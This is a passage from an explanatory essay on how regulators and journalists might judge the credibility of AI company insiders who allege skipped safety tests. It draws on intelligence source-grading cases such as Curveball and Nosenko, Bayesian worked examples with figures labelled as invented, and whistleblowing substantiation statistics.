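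The most famous British claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. MI6 got it from a source with a good record, who was quoting someone new. MI6 noted that the new person was connected to Iraqi opposition groups, and it later came to doubt one of the links in the chain. A grader who gave such a report a B would be grading the established source instead of the person who supposedly knew about the weapons, who was still an F. The grade for an AI employee who passes on a colleague's story has the same weakness.

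Two more reports, from September 2002, came through a reporting chain that MI6 no longer trusted by July 2003, when it withdrew them. After the war, their supposed original source told MI6 that he had never provided the information.

Passing reports on could also introduce errors. MI6, too, received Curveball's claims second-hand, with an important technical detail wrong. The correct version would have shown that the laboratories produced a wet slurry, which doesn't keep well and isn't suitable for stockpiling. That undermined the main grounds for thinking Iraq held recently made stocks.

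MI6 withheld one report from the defence specialists who could have judged its technical claims, because it wanted to protect the source. The report mattered to the government's September 2002 dossier. Limiting who reads an AI insider's account to protect the insider can also keep it from the people best able to notice its problems.

### Yuri Nosenko

The CIA did not get direct access to Curveball until it was too late. It held Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, in custody for more than four years, and also misjudged him for most of that time.

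In *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko*, a memo for the board that reviewed records on President Kennedy's assassination, Combs (1997) writes that Nosenko first contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected on 4 February 1964. Nosenko said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed Kennedy just over two months earlier, and that the KGB had played no part in the assassination.

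Parts of Nosenko's account of Oswald didn't match what the CIA believed about KGB procedure, so the CIA had good reason to be careful. But his handlers had already decided in 1962 that the KGB controlled him. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. When Nosenko described about ten of the same KGB operations as Golitsyn, the handlers saw an attempt to divert them from Golitsyn's leads. Some also believed that the KGB had a senior agent inside the CIA.

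Heuer, a CIA officer who later reviewed the files, describes how believers in this theory reinterpreted contrary evidence to fit it. Nosenko said the KGB had caught one of the CIA's Soviet agents by intercepting letters to him, which did not require a high-level agent. The believers concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect the high-level agent. When other Soviet sources supported Nosenko, the believers suspected them too, until the supposed plot included about a dozen people.

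In April 1964 the CIA confined Nosenko and began hostile interrogation. His interrogators were trying to make him confess and largely ignored what he said about KGB operations. They used the polygraph to pressure him, which made it worthless as a test. In 1967 they produced an 835-page report listing hundreds of gaps and contradictions in his story.

Many of the contradictions were real. Nosenko had lied and exaggerated, partly to hide embarrassing episodes in his past and partly to seem more important. When he admitted this, his interrogators took the admissions as further evidence that the KGB had sent him. Gordon Stewart, a senior CIA officer who reviewed the case, accepted that many of Nosenko's statements were false but thought that personal motives, bad memory and coincidence could explain them.

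In October 1967 the CIA switched to friendly questioning. Over nine months a security officer, Bruce Solie, tried to get as much information as possible and let Nosenko tell a coherent story. Solie concluded that he was genuine. Separately, three officers from the division that had accused Nosenko reread the evidence. They agreed to examine any anomaly that at least one of them thought important, which reduced the hundreds of problems to 14. Two of the three decided in his favour, and the third became much less sure of his guilt. By March 1969 Nosenko was working for the CIA as a consultant. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, gave Solie a medal for rehabilitating Nosenko, about four years after giving one to Tennant Bagley for exposing him as a plant.

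The best evidence for Nosenko was his record. Heuer, quoted in The Washington Times (2007), counted 238 Americans and about 200 foreigners of interest to the KGB whom Nosenko had identified or given leads to. In three of the most important cases he shared with Golitsyn, Nosenko's information was also more detailed and allowed Western services to shut down the KGB's operations.

His accusers answered that the KGB might sacrifice real secrets to make a false defector convincing. Heuer replies that nobody ever suggested a goal the KGB couldn't have reached by giving up less. Later defectors also reported no sign of such a plot, which would have been very hard to hide from all of them for decades. This is strong evidence, but most of it wasn't available in 1964. Bagley never accepted it, and he argued the case against Nosenko again in a 2007 book.

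A common way to test a source is to look for anything odd in their story. Heuer warns that this underrates accidents, mistranslations and misunderstandings, and overrates how well an outsider knows what is normal in a closed organization. Defection is also never normal, so a search for oddities will always find some. The same is true of an employee who publicly accuses an AI company of, for example, skipping a test. The timing may seem suspicious, and the employee may have inflated their job title. An inflated title is a reason to lower the employee's letter grade for reliability, but it is weak evidence about whether the company skipped the test, and someone still has to look for the message that cancelled it.

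Nosenko's interrogators took consistent answers as a sign that the KGB had prepared him well and inconsistent answers as a sign that he was lying, so nothing he said could clear him. Before questioning a source, a vetter should be able to say what evidence would clear the source as well as what would condemn them.

The CIA may have overcorrected after it cleared Nosenko. According to an editor's introduction to Heuer's article, the exoneration contributed to years of reluctance at the agency to suspect anyone, even Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who really was working for Moscow.

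## How far should one graded report change a belief?

The Admiralty code has no rule for combining the letter and the number, so readers must decide for themselves how much a graded report should change their minds.

In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposes using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to combine the letter and number in a grade. Tucker treats the number as the prior probability, or how likely the claim was before the report arrived, given everything else the analyst knew. The letter corresponds to the likelihood, or how probable it is that the source would make this report if the claim were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by how probable the report was overall, whether or not the claim is true.

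An analyst can't use Bayes' rule to turn a B2 grade into a probability. The rule requires knowing how often the source would make the report if the claim were false, and "usually reliable" doesn't specify that. "Probably true" has no fixed value either, and it can serve as a prior only if the grader ignored both the report and its source when choosing it. Otherwise, the reader counts them twice. The rule does show which questions a grader would have to answer.

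### The skipped-test example

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how the CIA tested the rule in this form, R = P × L:

- P is the prior odds, before the analyst considers the new evidence.
- L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.
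- R is the revised odds. They become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

For example, if a country is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is about to attack as when it isn't, a report of troop movements has a likelihood ratio of 2.

Suppose a regulator is considering whether an AI company skipped a promised safety test. All the figures here are invented. Before anyone speaks out, the regulator puts the probability that the company skipped the test at 0.20. If the company did skip it, the regulator thinks an insider would report it with probability 0.30, since most employees would keep quiet. If the company ran the test, an insider would say it hadn't with probability 0.05, because of a mistake or a lie. Then an insider claims that the company skipped the test.

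- Prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Likelihood ratio: 0.30 / 0.05 = 6
- Revised odds: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5
- Revised probability: 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 companies in this position, 20 skipped the test, and insiders at six of those 20 report it. The other 80 ran the test, but insiders at four of them report that it was skipped. Six of the ten reports are therefore true.

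One report has tripled the probability to 0.60, but a regulator who treated it as proof would still have a 40% chance of being wrong. The 0.60 also doesn't account for any denial by the company or any report from a second insider.

Tucker says a claim from a single source can never end up more probable than the source is reliable. The example contradicts this, because reliability as Tucker defines it (the likelihood) is 0.30, yet the claim's probability reaches 0.60. Insiders who seldom speak out can be convincing if they would speak out even less often when nothing was wrong.

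For the same reason, silence is weak reassurance. If no insider said anything, the likelihood ratio would be 0.70 / 0.95, and the probability would fall only from 0.20 to about 0.16.

### Which number matters most?

The table shows the probability that the company skipped the test, given one insider's report that it did. The chance that an insider would report this if the company did skip the test is 0.30 throughout.

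| Prior probability | False-report rate 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the last column, insiders are as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, so the report should not change the belief. That is one way to understand an E source. A source who usually says the opposite of the truth would be more useful, because their report would lower the probability that the claim is true.

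Doubling the prior odds has the same effect as doubling the likelihood ratio. But the false-report rate is the easiest figure to get badly wrong, because it is small and the formula divides by it. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.75. The regulator could get the same increase by raising the prior from 0.20 to 0.33, or the chance that an insider reports a real skipped test from 0.30 to 0.60. A vetter should therefore spend more time on how the insider could be wrong than on whether employees are brave enough to speak.

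Readers with different priors can still reach very different conclusions from the same report. Someone who trusted the company and started at 0.05 would reach only 0.24 after the report, while someone who started at 0.50 would reach 0.86. They could agree about the insider and still disagree about whether to open an inquiry.

Tucker blames some intelligence failures on analysts who forgot the prior probability. Curveball's claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories was much more specific than the claim that it had banned weapons, so it was less likely to be true. Analysts believed him partly because his account was so elaborate. Likewise, the claim that a company skipped a test because its head of product cancelled it by phone on a Friday can't be more probable than the claim that it skipped the test. Details make a claim more credible when someone can check them, or when a second source independently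 gives the same ones.

The opposite mistake is to keep the prior no matter what the sources report. In 1973, Israeli intelligence ignored warnings from human sources that Egypt planned to attack.

### What makes a source believable

"How often would this person say this if it weren't true?" is a hard question to answer all at once. David Schum, who studied how people reason from evidence, wrote with Jon Morris in 2007 about dividing it into smaller ones. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2013), in *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS*, use a similar division in a software assistant for analysts. It has five parts, which apply to the skipped-test claim as follows:

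- **Access:** Was the insider in a position to know whether the test ran?
- **Competence:** Did they understand what they saw? For example, they might not know that another team ran the test under a different name.
- **Honesty:** Do they believe what they are saying?
- **Objectivity:** Did they form the belief from the evidence, or because they expected or wanted it to be true?
- **Accuracy of observation:** Did they read the full test log or glance at a colleague's screen?

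Tecuci and colleagues warn that analysts may check only whether a source is honest and overlook the last two parts. Analysts may also confuse competence with honesty.

Tucker objects that a source doesn't have to understand a message to pass it on. An assistant can forward an email about a cancelled test without knowing anything about testing. Competence matters more when the insider reports a conclusion, such as "they never tested it properly".

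Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, distinguish how well a witness can tell what happened from how ready they are to report it. In their model, a poor observer who is very reluctant to make a claim can be as valuable as a good observer who is eager to make it.

The likelihood ratio helps in judging motive. A loyal employee who owns a lot of company stock might report a real skipped test with probability 0.15 and a false one with probability 0.01. The ratio is then 15, and a report raises the probability that the company skipped the test from 0.20 to 0.79. An employee in a bitter pay dispute might report a real one with probability 0.50 and a false one with probability 0.20. That ratio is 2.5, and the probability rises only to 0.38. Reluctance alone doesn't make a report stronger evidence, because the ratio stays the same if loyalty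 halves both true and false reports.

Insiders also often report a clue instead of the event itself. An employee might say they saw a message cancelling the test. The regulator then has to judge separately whether the message existed and what it would mean if it did, because a manager could have reinstated the test later.

Suppose there would be such a message in 40% of cases where a company skipped the test and 4% of cases where it ran it. The message itself would have a likelihood ratio of 10. But if the employee would report a real message with probability 0.30 and a non-existent one with probability 0.05, their report is much weaker:

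- If the company skipped the test: 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.15
- If the company ran the test: 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.06
- Likelihood ratio: 0.15 / 0.06 = 2.5

If such messages were ten times rarer in both cases, a real one would still have a ratio of 10, but the ratio for the employee's report would fall to about 1.2. Most reports of such a message would then be false. Schum and Martin conclude that the rarer the reported event, the more credible the witness generally has to be. An authentic copy of the message would avoid most of this drop in the ratio, so a regulator should ask for one before spending much time assessing the employee's character.

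### Second-hand reports

If an insider heard about the skipped test from a colleague, both people need vetting. Schum and Martin also ask whether the colleague told the insider any such thing.

Tucker multiplies the reliabilities along such chains. If someone passes on information with a reliability of 0.5, and a second person repeats it with a reliability of 0.9, the reliability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and it couldn't exceed 0.5 however careful the second person was.

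Tucker uses 0.45 to mean the share of the original information that survives to the end of the chain, not the probability that the story is true. To find that probability, a reader would also need the prior and the false-report rate.

How much a second-hand report should count depends on the errors made in passing it on. In the skipped-test example, suppose the colleague has the 0.30 and 0.05 chances of making the claim, and the insider repeats the colleague's stories 90% of the time. If the insider's only error is forgetting stories, true and false ones disappear at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 0.27 / 0.045, which is still 6, although information has been lost.

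But suppose the insider also misunderstands conversations, and 2% of the time reports a skipped test when the colleague did not mention one. The ratio then drops to about 4.4, and the probability after the report is 0.53 instead of 0.60. With several people in the chain, such misunderstandings can accumulate until a rumour is almost worthless. So it helps to ask the colleague directly, even if the insider is honest.

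### Objections to the numbers

The most common objection is that the figures are subjective. Nobody has counted how often AI employees falsely report skipped tests, and two analysts would choose different rates. Zlotnick replies that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, and that numbers make the disagreement visible. Tucker adds that a subjective probability can still be based on reasons, and compares it to the betting odds a person would consider fair.

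Tucker also argues that precision isn't needed when the competing probabilities are far enough apart. That argument is strongest when several detailed reports agree, but with a single insider, the imprecision matters. If the regulator can only narrow the false-report rate to between 0.03 and 0.10, the final probability is between 0.43 and 0.71. An honest summary would give that range instead of 0.60.

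Tecuci and colleagues use a scale from "no support" to "certain" instead of decimals. Their software takes the lower of two ratings, one for how believable the evidence is and one for how strongly it would support the claim if true. This is simpler, but it doesn't include the prior separately, and people may disagree about what "very likely" means, as Samet's captains did about "possibly true".

Tucker gives several reasons not to call an employee 98% reliable because 49 of their 50 past statements were true, though such a figure may seem more objective. Most sources have made too few checkable statements for a meaningful percentage. A good record on one subject also may not carry over to another, which is why Samet suggested keeping a separate record for each subject.

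A source can also report truthfully to make a lie believable, as Nosenko's accusers suspected he had. One damaging lie among many true but unimportant reports barely changes the source's hit rate, even though it may be the only report that mattered. An analyst could compare an important claim only with the source's other important claims, but there may be just one or two. Tucker would instead trace how the information in the report reached the source. This takes more work than consulting a score, but it is better suited to an insider who may make only one serious accusation in a career.

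Better figures also wouldn't stop analysts from doubting a source because the report sounds wrong. NATO's rule that analysts grade source and report separately is meant to prevent this. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who said in 1962 that they had seen what looked like missiles. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba would also doubt the refugees.

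A regulator who trusts the AI company might start with a prior of 0.05, which already allows for the company's good reputation. If the same trust leads them to raise the false-report rate from 0.05 to 0.15, they count that reputation twice, and the insider's report takes them to 0.10 instead of 0.24.

### How 22 soldiers used unreliable reports

Even when people have exact figures, they don't combine them as Bayes' rule requires. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested this on 22 US Army soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. Each test used two urns containing red and blue balls in opposite proportions, such as 90 red and 10 blue in one and the reverse in the other. Imaginary agents, who told the truth 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, reported the colours of balls drawn from one of the urns. The soldiers knew which agent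 was reporting, and had to choose the likelier urn and give the odds in its favour.

The soldiers chose the correct urn in all but one of the 1,320 main problems, but their odds were much less accurate. Johnson excluded one soldier for giving odds below 1, and 20 of the remaining 21 said they had worked out odds from the colours and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. Johnson tested this rule by taking the odds each soldier gave for a perfectly reliable agent and multiplying them by the reliability of the other agents. The results had an average correlation of 0.80 with the soldiers' actual answers, compared with 0.31 for Bayes' rule.

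Multiplying the odds by the agent's reliability can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an agent who is 60% reliable reports one red ball from the urns described above. If the report were certain, the odds in favour of the mostly red urn would be 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.84. But an agent who lies 40% of the time would often report red after drawing blue. Bayes' rule accounts for this and gives odds of only about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.58.

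The soldiers were generally too cautious when the agent was reliable and too confident when the agent was right only 60% of the time. The first error partly hid the second. Regulators who make the same mistakes with AI insiders will tend to give too little weight to a well-placed witness and too much to a dubious one with a dramatic story. But Johnson's soldiers knew each agent's exact reliability and had nothing at stake, and Johnson says the result needs testing on more realistic tasks.

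It may help to split the judgment into smaller questions. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to assess the evidence in invented court cases. The participants agreed with one another most when they judged each link in the reasoning separately and a formula combined their answers. This agreement doesn't prove their answers were right, because nobody knows the correct weight for such evidence.

Johnson suggested making analysts list what else could have happened when an unreliable source reports an event, but didn't test the idea. For the skipped test, the list might include that another team ran the test, that a manager reinstated it after it was cancelled, or that the employee invented the story. The regulator could then estimate how often each would lead to a false report, and add up the estimates before deciding how much to believe the insider.

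## What reliability grade would an AI company insider get?

An AI company insider would usually get an F. Most insiders who publicly accuse their company do so only once, so nobody outside has earlier reports of theirs to check. pangearesearch gives a first-time informant phoning in a tip as a typical F source, and an employee who emails a journalist about a skipped safety test is in the same position.

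Starting new sources at F is sensible because a good job shows what someone could have learned, but not whether they tell the truth about it. Curveball really was a chemical engineer, but he lied about Iraqi biological weapons. If graders gave a B to anyone with an impressive title, readers would wrongly assume that the source had been right before.

The grade also depends on who assigns it. A reporter who has relied on an engineer for two years, and has seen documents confirm most of what the engineer said, could reasonably give a B. A reporter at another newspaper who is hearing from the same engineer for the first time would give an F, and neither would be wrong. A few insiders, such as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, have made public claims that could be checked against later documents, so anyone grading them has at least the start of a track record to use.

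The criteria don't specify how long a record has to be. Suppose an insider has made three claims that outsiders could check, and all three were right. A source who is usually right 70% of the time would have about a one in three chance of doing this (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and one who is right half the time would have a one in eight chance. Three correct claims are therefore weak evidence for a B, and a cautious grader might give a C. Claims that were unlikely to be wrong, such as an engineer's prediction that the company will release another model this year, show very little about the source's reliability.

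A source can also lose the F by failing a check. If someone says they worked on the testing team and the vetter finds that they never did, they now have a record of one false report, and an E would be a fair grade.

### What an F leaves out

Suppose two people tell a regulator that a company skipped a promised test. One spent three years on the team that runs such tests, and the other spent six weeks as a sales contractor. Neither has reported before, so both get an F, and a reader who sees only the grade can't tell them apart. But a vetter could probably confirm both people's jobs and dates by checking a contract and asking a couple of former colleagues.

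Intelligence agencies can record this information separately. The US Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* includes a worksheet for screening sources, with spaces for their past jobs, dates, position and security clearance. It also has ratings for how knowledgeable the source is (A to C) and how cooperative they are (1 to 3). A new source can get a high knowledge rating on the first day.

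GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has used a short description for people whose communications it intercepts. The description covers who the person is, whether their access was direct or indirect, and whether their reporting record is reliable, uncertain or unknown, according to an internal document in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) decided to try the same approach. "Unknown" means much the same as F, but the reader still learns about the person's access.

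In this style, a description of the regulator's first source might read, "Access: direct. Identity: member of the testing team until two months after the model's release. Reliability: unknown." Because the second source's description would read "Access: indirect", the regulator would know to call the first source first.

An insider who approaches a journalist is trying to persuade the journalist of something, unlike people whose calls GCHQ intercepts, who don't know they are sources. The insider's description should therefore also cover how they came forward and what they might gain, as ODNI's source descriptors can.

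### A separate letter for each topic

If graders kept separate records for different subjects, as Samet suggested, one insider could have several letter grades. The philosopher Paul Thagard similarly defined reliability as the share of a person's claims on a given topic that turned out to be true, a definition Tucker quotes in *From Unreliable Sources*.

Access also varies by topic. The table shows what four kinds of insider could probably see. Its entries are inferred from what the jobs involve, and companies divide work differently, so a vetter would have to confirm them for each insider.

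| Insider | Safety test results | Compute budgets | Contracts | Board decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Full results for their own tests, summaries of others | Their own team's share | Few, perhaps those with outside testers | Second-hand |
| Training engineer | Scores tracked during training, but not always the final safety tests | Use on the runs they worked on, but not the company's total | Limits on rented computing power, but rarely the terms | Second-hand |
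| Policy lead | Summaries written for governments or the public | Headline figures | Agreements with governments that they helped negotiate | Briefings on policy matters |
| Board member | Summaries from executives | Totals the board approved | The largest ones | First-hand |

The most senior person isn't always the best source. A board member may know about the company's test results only from slides that executives prepared. If the slides were wrong, even an honest and capable board member would repeat the error. But the board member is the best witness to what executives told the board, which a junior tester can't know.

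Journalists often describe insiders by their seniority. For example, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, CNN, 2026) called Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, "relatively junior". Seniority helps readers judge how much influence someone had, but a description of their work would be more useful for judging access. The same article mentions an open letter on AI regulation that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed in July 2026. The label "AI company employee" doesn't show which of them had ever seen a safety test result.

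A single accusation can also require several kinds of access. The claim that a company skipped a promised test depends on what the company promised and what testing it did. A policy lead who negotiated the promise with a government would know exactly what the company had agreed to do, while a safety researcher would know what the testing team did. The researcher may sincerely believe that the company broke its promise, not knowing that the agreement covered only larger models. The policy lead may assume that the test took place because the company usually keeps its word. A grader should ask about the promise and the testing separately and note which one the insider saw firsthand.

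Insiders need wider access to know that something didn't happen than to know that it did. A researcher who watched a test fail only had to be present for that test. To know that nobody ran it, the researcher would need to know what every team and any outside firm hired by the company was doing. Often the most they can honestly say is "my team didn't run it, and my team normally would". That is still useful evidence, but it may be shortened in a headline to "company never ran test".

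### Old and partial access

*Human Intelligence Collector Operations* tells soldiers to record whether a source knows about each site or unit from experience or hearsay, and the date of that knowledge. Each site or unit needs its own date because a source may have visited one site last week and another two years ago.

The same practice would suit former employees. Someone who left an AI company in March may have witnessed a test in February, but they had no direct access to anything that happened in June, and if they talk about it, they are probably repeating what former colleagues told them. They may not make clear which events they witnessed, since people who have just left often still say "we".

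Claims about a single past event, such as the February test, hold up fairly well because whether it happened doesn't change, even though memories fade. Claims about what the company does in general go out of date. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a company changes how it tests its models. Six months after an employee leaves, the chance that the practice they remember is unchanged is about 53% (0.9^6). After a year, it is about 28%. The 10% is invented, but AI companies release models often and reorganize teams between releases, so a two-year-old description of a testing process may be mainly of historical interest.

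The exact date of departure can matter. A tester who left three weeks before a model's release can say that a test hadn't taken place before they left, but the company could have run it between then and the release. Access can also end before the job does. A manager may take an employee off a project after a disagreement, or remove their access to files on the day they give notice. The vetter should therefore ask when the insider last opened the relevant system.

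Companies also limit access for people who still work there. A company may let only a small group see an unreleased model, to protect trade secrets or prevent theft. Intelligence services call this compartmentation. An insider who says "I read the message that cancelled the test" either had access to the message or didn't, so compartmentation does little to weaken that claim. It weakens "nobody ran the test" much more, because another group could have run it without the insider's knowledge.

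In the skipped-test example, an insider wrongly reported a skipped test with probability 0.05. If secrecy between teams raised that to 0.15 without making the insider any less honest, the probability that the company skipped the test would be 0.33 after the report, instead of 0.60.

Compartmentation also makes it less reassuring when other employees say they never heard of a problem. If only 12 people worked on the test, several hundred colleagues who noticed nothing add almost no evidence against the insider's account. If an insider describes something outside their own compartment in detail, the vetter should ask how they found out. There may be a good answer, such as a shared folder with the wrong permissions.

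### How often are employees' allegations right?

A reader who sees an F might still want a rough idea of how likely the source is to be right. One option is to look at how often employees' accusations against their employers prove right.

The largest recent set of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that runs whistleblowing hotlines for other organizations. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization substantiated 44% of the allegations it investigated. The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous reports.

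An allegation counts as substantiated if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. Suppose an employee reports that a manager skipped a safety check and falsified the records. The report would count even if only the first part was true. The substantiation rate also excludes reports that contained too little information. If an organization receives 100 allegations, sets aside 20 for lack of information, substantiates 35 and rejects 45, its substantiation rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%, rather than 35%.

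The organization that received the report usually decides whether it was right, and it may prefer not to find itself at fault. Even excluding the highest and lowest tenths of organizations, the share of reports judged right ranged from 8% to 83%. Employees are unlikely to be ten times as truthful in one organization as in another, so much of the variation probably comes from what they report and how the organization investigates.

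The table shows that the subject of the allegation makes a big difference. Its figures pool reports from all organizations, so large organizations count for more than they do in the medians.

| Type of allegation | Substantiated | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% | 7% |
| Data privacy and protection | 74% | 8% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% | 18% |
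| Health and safety | 64% | 30% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% | 29% |
| Harassment | 45% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 32% | 40% |
| Retaliation | 16% | 31% |

The 69% rate for product quality and safety, the category that looks closest to a skipped AI test, is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI insider is right. The category made up only 0.69% of all reports, and its rate was 46% as recently as 2022. The rate for accounting fell from 61% to 46% in one year. Swings this large may reflect changes in which organizations use NAVEX or how they classify reports.

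The low figure for retaliation matters when an insider says that the company skipped a test and then punished them for objecting. An investigator can often settle the claim about the test by looking for a test log. The retaliation claim depends on why a manager acted, and the manager can usually offer another reason. A regulator who can't confirm the retaliation shouldn't treat that as strong evidence against the claim about the test.

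### Named and anonymous reports

The gap between 50% and 34% suggests that a name makes a report more believable, but the effect is probably smaller than the gap, because investigators can also go back to a named employee with questions. At the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing. Some true anonymous reports therefore fail because investigators can't get their questions answered.

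Anonymous and named reporters also report different things. Reports of data privacy problems are rarely anonymous, and most turn out to be right. Complaints about discrimination are more often anonymous and much harder to prove. So part of the gap may come from what is being reported, even if the two groups are equally honest.

The figures for different reporting channels also suggest that anonymity is not the main problem. At the median organization, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of hotline calls, yet organizations substantiated 39% of web reports and 33% of calls. They substantiated 60% of reports that arrived by other routes, mostly in person.

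People have good reasons to hide their names. Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler connects the high level of anonymous reporting to job insecurity and fear of retaliation. An honest AI employee with a mortgage and a work visa may have more reason to stay anonymous than a dishonest one with another job lined up.

"Anonymous" also means something different in a newspaper. A hotline investigator often doesn't know who sent an anonymous report, but a journalist who quotes "a former employee who asked not to be named" usually knows the person's name and may have checked their job and documents. The 34% figure doesn't apply to that source. It is a better estimate for an unsigned message-board post by someone who says they work at an AI company.

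### Studies of whistleblowing and fraud

Academic research adds less evidence for these rates than its volume suggests. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, whose managers reviewed the reports and recorded the outcomes. The data came from NAVEX, as Fox explains in *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, so the study isn't an independent check on NAVEX's own figures.

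Stubben and Welch (2018) say in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of the research, that more internal reports don't necessarily mean more problems. They may mean that managers are trying to find problems early. If an AI company received 200 internal safety complaints last year and its rival received five, the regulator shouldn't assume that the first company is more likely to have skipped a test, because employees at the second may have given up on complaining.

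Welch also writes, in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, that second-hand reports have proved more credible than people used to think. This is a reason not to dismiss an AI employee who is passing on a colleague's story. But a journalist, unlike a company investigator, often can't question the colleague, so errors made in retelling the story go uncorrected.

Research on fraud has examined who exposes it, rather than how reliable insiders are as sources. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied the frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. In a later abstract, Dyck and colleagues say that access to information helps explain who exposes fraud, which supports paying attention to an insider's role.

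Employees revealed 19% of the exposed frauds, but that figure doesn't measure how often employees' accusations were true. It could still be 19% if they had made ten false accusations for every true one, because the sample would exclude the false ones.

The same problem affects research on government enforcement. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,133 cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department brought between 1978 and 2012. Whistleblowers had complained in 145 of them, or 13%. In those cases, penalties against companies were about $77 million higher on average, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer, after the researchers adjusted for how serious the violations were.

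This suggests that employees give regulators valuable evidence, though whistleblowers may also come forward in cases that are worse in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study doesn't show how often whistleblowers are right, because Call and colleagues did not study allegations that led to no enforcement. The government decides whether to enforce, which removes the employer's conflict of interest, but it may decline to act on a true allegation because the evidence is weak or the offence is minor.

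Government decisions are also slow. Call and colleagues found that cases with a whistleblower took about ten months longer overall, an increase of 10.9%, which implies that cases without one took more than seven years. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, the published version by Call, Martin and colleagues, adds that regulators start proceedings sooner when there is a whistleblower. Still, a newspaper that waited for an official finding before replacing an insider's F might wait for most of a decade.

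### Using the rates for AI insiders

A substantiation rate describes allegations that employees have already made, so it corresponds to the probability after a report, not the prior. In the skipped-test example, the prior is 0.20 and the probability after a report is 0.60. A regulator who used NAVEX's median to set a prior of 0.44 and then applied the example's likelihood ratio of 6 would double-count the employee's decision to speak and get 0.82.

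The regulator also cannot work out the likelihood ratio from the rate alone. A claim that ends up with a probability of 0.44 could have started at 0.20 with a ratio of about 3, or at 0.05 with a ratio of about 15. The source in the second case would be far more reliable.

The rates work better as a check on the final answer. The 0.60 in the example is higher than NAVEX's 50% for named reporters, so a regulator who reaches it should be able to explain why this insider deserves more belief than an ordinary employee with a complaint. The reason should be something like direct access to the test log, rather than a confident manner on a podcast.

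Even this use needs caution, because AI safety claims differ from most hotline reports. The largest category in NAVEX's data, with 26% of reports, is general human resources. Those reports usually involve a workplace rule and an investigator who can see the relevant files. An AI insider may call the company's testing "inadequate" when no agreed standard exists, and an outsider may see none of the files.

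People who speak publicly are also an unusual group. Some have already complained internally and failed to convince anyone, which could mean that they were wrong or that the company didn't want to hear it. They can also lose their jobs for going public, which discourages people with a weak case, but probably many with a strong one too. It isn't clear whether these effects make public accusations more or less accurate than hotline reports.

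For a specific factual claim from a named employee who had direct access, a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 that the claim is true seems a reasonable range to compare the final answer with. This range is a judgement, and nobody has measured the actual probability for AI companies. It at least casts doubt on the idea that employees who accuse their employers are nearly always right, or nearly always bitter and wrong.

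### Motive, for those who leave and those who stay

Companies sometimes suggest that a former employee is speaking out of resentment or for attention. The vetter should ask about both, and about any new job at a competitor. But Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that employees mostly "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The main exception was fraud against the US government, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money recovered. Those rewards helped to expose fraud without leading to more frivolous lawsuits, so even an obvious financial motive may not make accusations less accurate.

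Current employees also have motives, and journalists seem less likely to ask about them. An employee with a lot of company stock could lose a lot of money if customers or investors believed the company had skipped a safety test. If that employee says publicly that the company ran the test, the vetter should find out how much stock they own and when they can sell it. The vetter should also check this for former employees, since some keep their stock. A former employee who still owns shares could lose money by accusing the company, so greed is a poor explanation for the accusation.

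## How should a company's denial count against an insider's claim?

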